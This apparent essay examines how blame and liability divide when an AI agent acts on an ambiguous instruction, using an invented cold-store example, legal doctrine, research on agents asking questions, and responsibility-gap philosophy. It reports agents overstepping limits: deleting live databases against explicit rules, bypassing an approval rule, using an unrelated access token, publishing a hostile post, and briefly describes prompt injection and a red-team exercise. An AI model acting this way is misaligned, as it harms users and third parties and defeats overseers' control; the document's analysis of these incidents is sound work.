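# Dividing blame when an AI agent carries out an ambiguous instruction and causes harm

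## The problem, the parties and an example

An AI agent is software built on a model, usually a large language model, that plans steps and uses tools to reach a goal someone has given it. It can delete files, book flights, send payments or change the settings of a building itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer. The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts and whose instruction it follows.

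People write these instructions in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. "Clean up the shared folder" may mean sorting it or emptying it. An agent can choose a reading that the words allow but the principal never intended, and act on it before anyone notices. If someone suffers a loss as a result, the principal can truthfully say they meant something else, and the company that built the agent can point out that the agent followed the words. The dispute is then over how to divide the blame and the cost of compensation among those two and anyone else who contributed to the loss.

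### The cold store

An invented example contains all the parts of the problem. A warehouse owner subscribes to a building-management agent that runs the building's lighting, heating and power. The owner rents one room, a cold store, to a tenant who keeps frozen food there. At six o'clock on a Friday evening, the owner types, "switch off everything not in use over the weekend", meaning the lights, the office heating and the forklift chargers.

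The agent checks each of the building's circuits for signs of use. The sensor on the cold store's door has recorded no opening for two days, so the agent treats the room as not in use and cuts its power. It posts a list of everything it has switched off, but the owner does not open the list until Monday. On Saturday morning, while the food is still good, the rising temperature sets off an alarm on the tenant's phone, which the tenant ignores. By Monday the stock, worth $100,000, has spoiled.

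No component malfunctioned. The door had stayed shut, the switch worked, and the agent's action was consistent with the wording of the instruction. A closed freezer room is "not in use" in the sense that nobody is going in or out, but it is still being used constantly to keep food cold, which is its purpose.

### Literal misexecution and its neighbours

Literal misexecution is when an agent does something that the words of an instruction permit but the principal didn't mean. The field has no settled name for it. Bryan, Severi and colleagues call it "misinterpretation of instructions" in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a 2025 study from the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. In their example, a user discussing one record in a database table asks the agent to "get rid of it", which could refer to the record or the table, and the agent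 deletes the whole table.

Real cases are seldom so clear. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses one that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Yao's terms, Heyneman had set the "what" and the agent had chosen the "how". Buying a sponsorship is one way to get access to Davos, so whether the instruction permitted it depends on how much freedom one thinks the agent had to choose the means. Yao accepts that the usual legal language of authorization can support either answer here. The case is borderline under the definition, and many real disputes probably will be too.

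Four other failures look similar from the victim's side, and each changes who might be to blame.

An agent may also disobey a clear order. If the owner had added "but leave the cold store on" and the agent had cut the power anyway, the meaning of the order would not be in dispute. In the best-known example, from July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of another company, SaaStr, during a freeze on changes. The user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the incident offline in two versions. In one, the software tests that the agent might run used the live database; in the other, they used a temporary copy. Current models wiped live data in about half of the sessions where tests used the live database and in none of the 15 sessions where they used the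 copy. Running a test does not look like making a change unless one knows which database the test uses. Some apparent disobedience may therefore happen because the agent does not recognise that the order applies to what it is doing.

An agent may also invent facts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The cold-store agent would have made the same kind of error if it had cut the power because of a move-out notice it had fabricated, but it drew the wrong conclusion from true facts.

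An outsider can take control of an agent through prompt injection. The attacker plants text in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a browsing agent that reads such text on a page and starts sending data to the attacker's server. In these cases the attacker is a deliberate wrongdoer, and the wording of the principal's instruction hardly matters.

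Finally, an agent may pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for an agent that changes its own intermediate goals without checking with the user. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, mentions an agent that diverted computing hardware to mine cryptocurrency. The cold-store agent, by contrast, was pursuing the owner's aim of saving power over the weekend.

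Nobody seems to have counted how often literal misexecution itself causes harm on exactly this definition. The nearest figures suggest that attackers are not the main cause. Of 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang, Alam and colleagues examined, 62 involved no attacker, and the agent did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of damage to users' files and traces 130 of them at least partly to an action that did not match the user's intent, 56 to instructions the model failed to follow and 21 to prompt injection. But the 130 include cases outside the definition, such as agents that deleted files when the user had asked to archive them, which no reading of "archive" permits. *AgentRx* (2026), which describes a method for finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong, uses a label closer to the definition,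 "under-specified intent". That label accounts for a third of the failed runs in one set of tests, about a fifth in another and none in two more, so the rate evidently depends a great deal on the task.

Choosing a label for a failure goes some way towards choosing whom to blame. *Who Owns This Agent?* lists "goal misinterpretation" under "agent-side failures", and in the same passage traces unintended harm to a well-meaning operator who misspecifies or misconfigures the agent. When an instruction is ambiguous, both descriptions fit the same event, since one can say either that the agent misread the owner or that the owner misspoke.

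The Singapore paper reasons that when an agent follows its instructions, existing law can "look through" the agent to the intention of the person who gave them, but that problems arise when the agent deviates from the instructions or interprets them unexpectedly. Literal misexecution is hard to classify this way because the agent follows the instruction as written but departs from the intention behind it. IMDA works through an easier case in detail, in which a personal assistant told to ask before any high-impact step hacks into a cloud provider's servers without asking.

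### The parties

Five roles matter in dividing the blame. The principal gives the instruction. The deployer is the firm that uses the agent in its own business, and is often also the principal. The developer builds the technology, though this role may be split between two companies, one that trains the underlying model and another that turns it into a product. The tool provider supplies what the agent uses to act, such as the software connection to a switch. The third-party victim is harmed but did not give the instruction.

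IMDA divides the parties more finely. It separates companies that offer platforms for building agents from those that coordinate an agent's steps, and it treats its categories as archetypes that one organization can combine. It also points out that model developers have the most influence over an agent's general behaviour but know the least about where people will use it, while deployers and users know the setting but can do little about the model's basic behaviour.

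AI agents can also harm people who have never used them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 documented incidents and found such victims in some of the cases where the agent worked with little supervision. In one of these, Kiro, an Amazon agent, was fixing a bug in 2025 when it bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, cutting off customers who had never dealt with Kiro.

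The cold-store tenant has a lease with the owner but no contract with the developers or the tool provider, and did not know that an agent controlled the power.

The building's system labelled the circuit "cold store", and the agent could read both the label and a meter showing that the cooling equipment was drawing power. The agent had no access to the lease. The product has a setting that makes it ask for approval before it cuts a circuit, but the developer ships the product with that setting off, and the owner never turned it on.

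| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse owner (principal and deployer) | The room was a cold store with a tenant's stock inside; the agent could cut any circuit | Named the equipment to switch off, excluded the cold store, turned on approvals, or read the list on Friday night |
| Product developer | Customers give short instructions, and some of their buildings contain refrigeration; nothing about this room | Required approval for refrigeration circuits, tested the product on vague instructions, or warned customers about them |
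| Model developer | Its models sometimes misread instructions; nothing about this product's customers | Trained the model to handle unclear instructions better, or told product developers about the weakness |
| Tool provider (door sensor and switches) | What the sensor measured and which circuits the switches controlled | Offered a lock against remote shutdown of refrigeration |
| Tenant (victim) | The stock needed constant cold; from Saturday morning, the temperature was rising | Answered the alarm, called the owner, or moved the stock |

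Some of the possibilities in the right-hand column would have been far more harmful than others. Whether the agent should have asked before acting is a separate matter, which depends partly on how burdensome such questions are.

### Blame, liability and payment

People who ask who is "responsible" for the spoiled food may be asking about moral blame, which depends on who behaved badly given what they knew and could have done. They may be asking about legal liability, or whom a court can order to compensate the tenant. Or they may want to know who bears the financial loss after insurers have paid and the parties have settled among themselves. A different person can be responsible in each sense.

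A hospital, for example, may have to compensate a patient for harm that was not its fault. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *AI liability*, a National Health Service trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the trust would have to bear the cost itself.

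Who should be liable also depends on the reason for imposing liability. The lawyers whom IMDA convened agreed that accountability, compensation and deterrence all matter, weighed against the wish not to stifle innovation. Compensation can come from anyone able to pay, but accountability requires holding the party at fault liable.

The names of the legal routes to compensation recur throughout the debate. These routes are broadly similar in England, Singapore and the United States, though the details differ.

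- **Tort** is the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. It lets a victim claim against someone with whom the victim has no agreement.
- **Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused a loss of a kind the defendant could reasonably have foreseen.
- **Strict liability** does not depend on proof of carelessness. It commonly applies to defective products and to unusually dangerous activities.
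- **Vicarious liability** is liability for a wrong done by someone else. If the warehouse owner's employee had carelessly typed the instruction at work, the owner could have to answer for the employee's carelessness.

More than one party can be liable for the same loss, and the victim's own carelessness can reduce the award. Many courts assign each party, including the victim, a percentage of the fault.

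Foreseeability matters a good deal for AI agents because unexpected behaviour is their characteristic risk. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that a defendant need not have foreseen the exact way in which the harm came about. In the cold-store case, it would be enough for this element that cutting power to the wrong circuit could foreseeably spoil someone's goods, even if nobody predicted that an agent would mistake a closed door for a sign of disuse. Foreseeability alone would not make anyone liable, because a party that took reasonable care is not negligent. The Law Commission calls cases in which no one is liable for harm an AI system has caused "liability gaps", and adds that plenty of ordinary harms also leave the victim with no one to sue.

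The AI agent itself cannot be held liable because it is not a legal person and can neither own money nor be a defendant. The word "agent" can also cause confusion because it has different meanings in computing and law. In computing, an agent is a system that takes in information and acts towards a goal. In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for a principal, often in dealings with others. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) points out that this legal relationship requires both sides to agree, which current AI agents cannot do. A manager who signs leases on the warehouse owner's behalf is a legal agent, while the software that switched off the cold store is an agent only in the computing sense.

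## How an AI agent comes to act on the wrong reading

The agent went through several steps between the owner's message on Friday evening and the loss of power in the cold store, and somebody could have stopped the error at each one. The sequence below is simplified, since real agents often repeat these steps several times and revise their plans as they learn more.

### From the instruction to the harm

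The owner could have typed "switch off the lights, the office heating and the forklift chargers", which would have left very little to interpret, but people often leave things out. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 recorded sessions between people and coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. It therefore seems unrealistic to rely on the principal's wording alone, and the agent may be able to work out a good part of what is missing.

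The agent interprets the words using its context, which is everything else it can see. The cold-store agent had no access to the lease, but the owner could have added a note that a tenant kept frozen food in the room. The product developer could have made the agent check the meter before treating any circuit as idle, and the tool provider could have stated in the sensor's documentation that a closed door does not mean an unused room.

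Next, the agent settles on a reading, in this case that a room nobody enters is not in use. A language model generates its next step from the text it has so far, without necessarily listing and comparing the possible readings, and its choice may show only in its actions. The model developer has the most influence over this choice, through training, but the product developer can add standing instructions, for example that "not in use" never covers refrigeration.

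The agent then turns its reading into a plan, in this case a list of circuits to cut. It posted the list only after acting. If the product developer had made the agent post the list first and wait, the owner could have spotted the cold store on it.

At the tool call, the agent sends the command to the switch. A confirmation step or narrower permissions can still stop it. The owner could have withheld access to the refrigeration circuit, or the tool provider could have offered a lock. A lock works however badly the agent has misunderstood the instruction, whereas a confirmation step depends on somebody paying attention. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, but Anthropic cited "approval fatigue" as a reason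 for building a more automatic mode.

The harm came last, and because frozen food takes hours to spoil, the owner and the tenant both still had time to act. When an agent deletes a database, the harm is usually immediate.

### When a question is worth its cost

The agent could also have asked the owner what the instruction meant. A simple rule for deciding when to ask compares the cost of the question with the loss it might prevent:

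ask when c < p × L

Here c is the cost of asking, including the principal's time and any delay, p is the probability that the agent's reading is wrong, and L is the loss if it is. Suppose interrupting the owner costs $2 and the agent's reading has a 5% chance of being wrong. The table compares the cold store with a $20 errand, such as ordering printer paper when the agent is slightly unsure of the size.

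| | Cold store | Errand |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of asking (c) | $2 | $2 |
| Chance the reading is wrong (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Loss if it is wrong (L) | $100,000 | $20 |
| Expected loss (p × L) | $5,000 | $1 |
| Asking pays when p is above | 0.002% | 10% |

For the cold store, the agent should ask even if it is almost certain of its reading, because a 1-in-50,000 chance of error is enough to justify a question that costs $2. For the errand, it should order the paper without asking.

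L has to include losses to other people. The food belonged to the tenant, and an agent that counted only the owner's property might have estimated L as close to zero. The burden of a question also varies. If the building has 40 circuits and the agent asks about each one, the owner may stop reading before reaching the one that matters. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, point out that an agent asking fifty questions per task would be slower than doing the work by hand. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied software tasks with missing details, adds that surplus questions can fill the agent's context with irrelevant or unusable information, which offsets what the agent learns from them.

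The rule also depends on two assumptions that are often false. One is that the agent notices the ambiguity. The cold-store agent treated the closed door as settling the matter, so its own estimate of p was presumably near zero and the rule gave it no reason to ask. Suppose an agent notices this kind of ambiguity 40% of the time. Even if every question it asks prevents the error, the average expected loss falls only from $5,000 to $3,000, however little time the questions take.

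The other assumption is that the answer resolves the ambiguity. If the agent had asked, "Shall I switch off everything not in use?", the owner would have said yes and the food would have spoiled anyway. It would have worked to ask, "The cold store is drawing power. Should it stay on?" If r is the probability that the answer corrects a wrong reading, the rule becomes c < r × p × L. With r at 50%, asking about the cold store is worth $2,500, which is still far more than it costs.

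This is a rule about costs only. Whether anyone has a legal duty to seek clarification is a matter for agency law.

### Whether agents notice and ask

Researchers have tested the first assumption mostly on coding agents, where a program can check the results. Ji and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the cold store case. They gave agents routine maintenance jobs on live software, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 tasks, 2,208 in all. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system. A vague version might refer to "the old one" when several objects fitted that description. The agents ran with confirmations switched off, and a program compared the system before and after each run.

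Across five combinations of a model and a harness (the software that runs the model's commands), agents touched the wrong object or went further than necessary in 27% to 46% of runs. Among runs in which the agent did something, the range was 56% to 68%. How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. About 68% of the agents' actions were correct and no broader than necessary when the instruction named the target exactly, compared with under 9% when the reference was vaguest.

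Agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the combination of model and harness. Both accounted for much of the difference. Agents using the model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit tool. If so, a product developer can change how often an agent asks without retraining the model.

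Of the two factors in the asking rule, the agents responded to something like p, asking more often as the target became less certain, but hardly to L. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have spread. The exact rates probably don't carry over, because the test used only two levels of danger and models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are well behind today's best. Even so, insensitivity to the stakes is a worrying flaw in an agent that controls a freezer.

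Trinh and colleagues tested stronger models and gave them a tool for asking a simulated person questions. They took 300 software and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each. With all the facts supplied, the four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to find the gaps and ask, they solved 5% to 39%. On the software tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The scores are low partly because an agent that misses one gap fails the whole task, but the models also missed many gaps. On the database tasks, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, asked questions that covered 61% of the gaps, and GPT-5.3-Codex asked questions that covered 14%.

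Trinh and colleagues also ran the database tasks with Claude unable to inspect the database, leaving it only the written request. The share of gaps it asked about dropped from 61% to 11%. This suggests that many ambiguities become apparent only once the work has started. "Switch off everything not in use" seems clear until someone finds a compressor running behind a closed door. A product that lets its agent ask questions only at the start would miss cases like this.

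It does seem possible to train models to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for asking relevant questions, and it became better both at asking and at finishing tasks, including in a domain it had not been trained on. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to seek clarification, which it did for 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set. It decided correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases, including those that needed no question. These results suggest that silent guessing is not a fixed property of language models, though they don't show that the habit of asking would persist inside a building-management product.

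### Whether the answer helps

The second assumption has more support, at least when the person knows the answer. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client, and then had to build the software without further help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the tests on 6% of tasks when it could not ask, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The agents had explicit orders to ask, so the experiment measures how much answers help, not whether agents notice that they need them.

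When Li and colleagues quizzed each of the nine models after its conversation with the client, the models gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. In the rule, r was therefore high but below one, and it would be lower for an agent that asked the wrong question.

Sometimes the principal doesn't know the answer either. Liu and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a feature that retries the payment. According to the shop's records, a timed-out payment has usually gone through already, so the new feature charges customers twice. The owner has not seen the records, so asking would not help much, and the agent has to check them itself.

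Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks on this pattern, each with requirements that the simulated user did not know but the agent could discover. The success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the complete one. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, rather than as a complete specification, raised the share of requirements they met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 points. In an audit of 100 failed runs, 21 failed mainly because the agent ran a check that displayed the problem but never fixed it. The cold-store agent similarly had access to a meter showing that the equipment was running. Unlike the simulated users, the warehouse owner knew about the stock, so one well-chosen question would have been enough.

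### What developers tell their models

The two developers with the best-known published rules both reject purely literal reading. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in training its Claude models. The document tells Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, consider standards the user might never think to mention, and ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity".

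Keeping a cold store cold seems to be such an unstated standard. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to use good judgment, where relevant, about the interests of people other than its principals, which on a natural reading would include the tenant. But they say excessive caution has real downsides, and they warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, illustrates a misread instruction with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI says the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", and take extra care with actions that are difficult to reverse, such as deleting a file. In a companion piece, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI adds that it expects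 agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

Those two expectations conflict in the cold store case. The agent filled in a missing detail, what counts as "in use", and the side effect was the loss of the food. Phrases such as "genuine ambiguity" and "as appropriate" leave the model to decide how much doubt should make it ask. The asking rule suggests that it should take much less doubt when the stakes are higher, but the experiment by Ji and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that models adjust in that way. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

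### Davos, PocketOS and two other incidents

Yao, citing the *New York Times*, recounts that the agent in the Davos case reached the $31,000 sponsorship deal by contacting people connected with the event and negotiating with a Swiss businessman. When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him from attending. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman shared with the agent or something the agent chose without asking him. How the loss might be divided depends on which liability proposal is adopted.

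Under the asking rule, the agent clearly should have asked. The question would have cost more than $2, because the agent would have had to wait until Heyneman woke up and might have lost the opportunity. But even if the delay cost $300, asking was worthwhile if the chance of error was above about 1%. Most people who ask for a speaking slot would probably want to hear about a $31,000 bill first. A spending limit, or a confirmation step before any payment commitment, would have prompted the same question even if the agent hadn't noticed a problem.

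Agents can also respond to a request far too broadly. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers tried to make agents misbehave. In one case, a dispute over keeping information confidential ended with an agent disabling its entire email client because it had no tool for deleting individual emails. The agent didn't properly check that the sensitive information was gone. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the case shows that this can happen but not how often.

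A broad mandate creates a related problem. Yao describes a February 2026 report by a software maintainer who had rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then wrote and published a personal "hit piece". The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, submit code, respond to comments and write blog posts with minimal instructions, and had not reviewed the post. Permission to write blog posts, read literally, includes hostile ones. The agent had no single unclear phrase to ask about, so a review before publication would have been a more dependable safeguard than a habit of asking.

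The PocketOS incident of April 2026 looks similar but belongs in a different category. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a problem with its login credentials while working in the staging environment, a separate copy used for testing, at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent tried to fix the problem on its own initiative. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database, which also deleted the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the cloud platform did not ask anyone to confirm it.

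Ji and colleagues treat this as underspecification because the instruction did not enforce the limit to the staging environment. But Brinsa reports that PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules and that the agent broke them. If so, the incident is closer to disobedience than to literal misexecution, because the agent was not acting on any permitted reading of its instructions. Either way, a token that could not delete live data would have prevented the loss. Restricting permissions also helps against plain errors of execution. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes a handful of cases in which OpenAI's model tried to redirect a temporary folder and wiped the user's home directory instead. OpenAI responded in part by steering users towards more restrictive permission settings.

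## Who is morally to blame

More than one party could have prevented each of these losses. That alone does not make any party morally to blame, because people can fail to prevent a harm without doing anything wrong.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions, which go back to Aristotle, for blaming a person for a harm. The person must have had control over what they did, and must have known, or been able to know, its likely consequences. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which discusses agents that test computer systems by attacking them, calls these conditions freedom and "epistemic competence", meaning an understanding of one's intentions and their consequences. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* applies much the same test to the driver of an automated car. Blaming the driver for failing to intervene is legitimate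 only if one can actually expect drivers to foresee and prevent the danger.

Both conditions come in degrees. Ignorance is an excuse only if the person isn't to blame for it. A driver who doesn't know that the brakes are worn because they skipped every service is still to blame if the brakes fail and cause a crash.

The warehouse owner controlled the wording, the settings and whether to read the list on Friday night. The owner also knew what was in the room, but not that the agent would take a closed door as a sign of disuse. How far that ignorance excuses the owner depends on the owner's past experience with the product. Trusting the agent once more was a small lapse at most if it had handled similar instructions for a year without trouble, but sending the same message would be reckless if it had switched off the wrong equipment twice that month.

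The product developer knew nothing about this cold store, but it did know that customers write short instructions and that some of their buildings contain refrigeration. That seems to be enough for blame, because the missing precaution was a general one. Requiring approval for refrigeration circuits would have protected every such customer. The model developer stands further back. It knew that its models sometimes misread instructions, so one could fault it for poor training or for not warning product developers, but it is a stretch to blame it for the spoiled food in particular. (Philosophers also disagree about whether a company can deserve blame itself, or only the people in it.)

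The tenant may meet the two conditions better than anyone. Because of the alarm, the tenant knew of the specific danger from Saturday morning and could have saved the stock with a phone call. But the tenant failed only to protect their own property. That was imprudent and weakens their complaint against the others, but it didn't wrong anyone else.

The agent had access to the label "cold store" and to the meter reading, and it sent the command. Most people would blame a human caretaker who did the same. Software is harder to blame, and this difficulty is one of the premises of the best-known argument in this field.

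### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when an agent's action causes harm but no one seems fairly to blame for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in a 2004 article about machines that learn. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, goes through the argument party by party for today's AI agents. The steps are roughly as follows.

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
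2. Manufacturers cannot predict or fully control what a learning machine will do.
3. Users cannot predict how the machine will carry out their requests, even though they made them.
4. The machine is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
5. Nobody else is a better candidate.
6. So when the machine causes harm in an unforeseen way, nobody deserves blame.

Matthias thought that society would have to choose between giving up such machines and living with the gap. In a 2007 article on autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to a robot that kills people it should have spared. The programmers may have warned the army that the robot would sometimes choose the wrong target. The commanding officer has less control as the robot makes more of its own choices. Punishing the robot is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow went further than Matthias and concluded that using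 such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths.

The argument's weak point, at least for ambiguous instructions, is its claim about prediction. Moral blame here, like negligence, does not require anyone to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. A parent who leaves matches with a small child can foresee a fire without knowing what will burn. Similarly, the owner and the product developer could both have foreseen that an agent with a vague instruction and access to every circuit might switch off something important.

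A true gap in blame would require a misreading that nobody had reason to expect. Suppose the owner had typed "switch off the lights in Unit 4", and an electrician who has since died had wired the cold store's compressor to the lighting circuit without recording it. The food would spoil and no living person would be at fault. But the same thing could happen if the owner flipped the switch by hand, so this looks more like an ordinary accident than a problem that AI agents have created.

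### Replies to the argument

Many critics blame the decision to delegate, because someone who cannot predict what an agent will do knows this and chooses to use it anyway. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, the user who gave an agent authority remains responsible for its foreseeable actions, as long as the model and the tool contain no hidden malicious instructions. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats an agent's escape from its test environment as "a human design failure" of containment and denies that accountability passes to the machine.

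This reply works when the delegation was careless, as letting an agent control refrigeration with approvals off may well have been. But people also delegate sensibly and have bad luck, and if the risk was reasonable, it is hard to see what they did wrong in taking it. Luck also complicates blame for careless delegation. If two equally careless owners sent the same message on the same evening, and one happened to have an empty cold store, most people would put more blame on the other, whose tenant lost $100,000. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether they would be right to.

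Another reply is that the gap appears only if one looks for a single culprit. Ethicists use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no one person is clearly responsible. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), on people who turn to chatbots for advice, lists engineers, designers, service providers, platform owners, regulators and users, none of whom controls a particular output. Each can play down its own share of responsibility by pointing to the system's complexity, which the paper calls "mutual deflection".

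Blame is harder to trace when many people contribute to a harm, but they can still be blameworthy. In the cold store case, the owner, the product developer and perhaps the tool provider each failed to take an easy precaution, and each can deserve blame for that omission. Shares of moral blame don't have to add up to 100%, unlike the shares a court assigns when it divides a sum of money. If two guards both fall asleep on duty, each is fully to blame for sleeping. But if every party took reasonable care, none of them is to blame.

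Some philosophers suggest that people can take responsibility for harm without being at fault. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child without being at fault. The driver will feel something that a bystander does not, and most people would think badly of a driver who merely shrugged. Maximilian Kiener has similarly argued that a person or company can choose to take responsibility for what an AI system does, and would then owe the victim an explanation, an apology or repair.

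Companies have differed in how much responsibility they accept. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes how Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its self-driving cars collided with a bus in February 2016. After a fatal crash that May involving a Tesla on Autopilot, Tesla emphasized that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility". Both companies promised to improve their software. The contrast suggests a practical problem with relying on companies to accept responsibility voluntarily, since they can just as easily assign it to their customers.

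Taking responsibility also does not make anyone a wrongdoer. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the legal philosophers von Hirsch and Simester, who argue that when the state labels people as culpable, it "should get it right". The product developer could decently offer to pay for the tenant's stock and change the default setting even if it had done nothing wrong, but that offer would not justify punishing it.

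John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and the guilt and blame can do real damage to the person who has to choose. Handing such a choice to a machine may spare people that burden. This could apply to an agent that must decide which of two tenants' freezers to keep running during a power shortage. It doesn't fit the actual cold store, where keeping the power on would have wronged nobody. Welcoming responsibility gaps also has a drawback, since parties who expect no blame have one less reason to be careful.

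Ordinary morality seems to support a more modest version, that some harms are accidents and that the victim may need money more than someone to blame. Several proposed liability regimes are based on this idea.

### Whether the AI agent can deserve blame

The case for blaming the agent starts with what it did. It chose one reading of the instruction, had access to evidence against that reading, and acted. It could give reasons if asked, and a correction would change its behaviour for the rest of the session. If the purpose of blame is to change behaviour, that may seem enough. Companies are a partial precedent, since many people blame them without supposing they have feelings.

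*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) presents the opposing case. It ties moral responsibility to the capacity to bear commitments, so that an action has an author who can stand behind it, and argues that a language model lacks this capacity because it generates text one probable piece at a time. The conclusion may be correct, but the mechanism alone doesn't establish it, since human decisions also come from processes that look nothing like commitment when described cell by cell. A defender of the argument has the harder task of showing that nothing in the model's longer-run behaviour amounts to a commitment.

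A simpler problem is deciding which thing to blame. It could be the single run that cut the power, which ended that evening. It could also be the model, which was running in thousands of other products at the same time, or the building-management product. None of them loses anything when the tenant is angry with it.

An agent's limited knowledge also makes it harder to blame. Shapira and colleagues placed the agents in their exercise at the third of six levels of autonomy. The agents could carry out defined tasks alone, but could not reliably recognize when a task exceeded their competence and hand it to a person. These were particular agents in early 2026, and later ones may do better. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a possible progression in which people treat an AI agent first as an artifact, then as a minor, and only later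 as a responsible individual. The comparison with a minor is useful because people can assign a child some blame while still holding the parents mostly responsible.

In the cold store case, then, it makes little difference whether the agent deserves some blame of its own, but it matters a great deal if blaming the agent leads people to excuse the owner or the developer, who could have done better and can pay. Proposals to make AI systems legal persons raise a similar worry.

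### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people in automated systems can act like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to take over a confusing situation at short notice. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on a design that had left them little practice at flying by hand.

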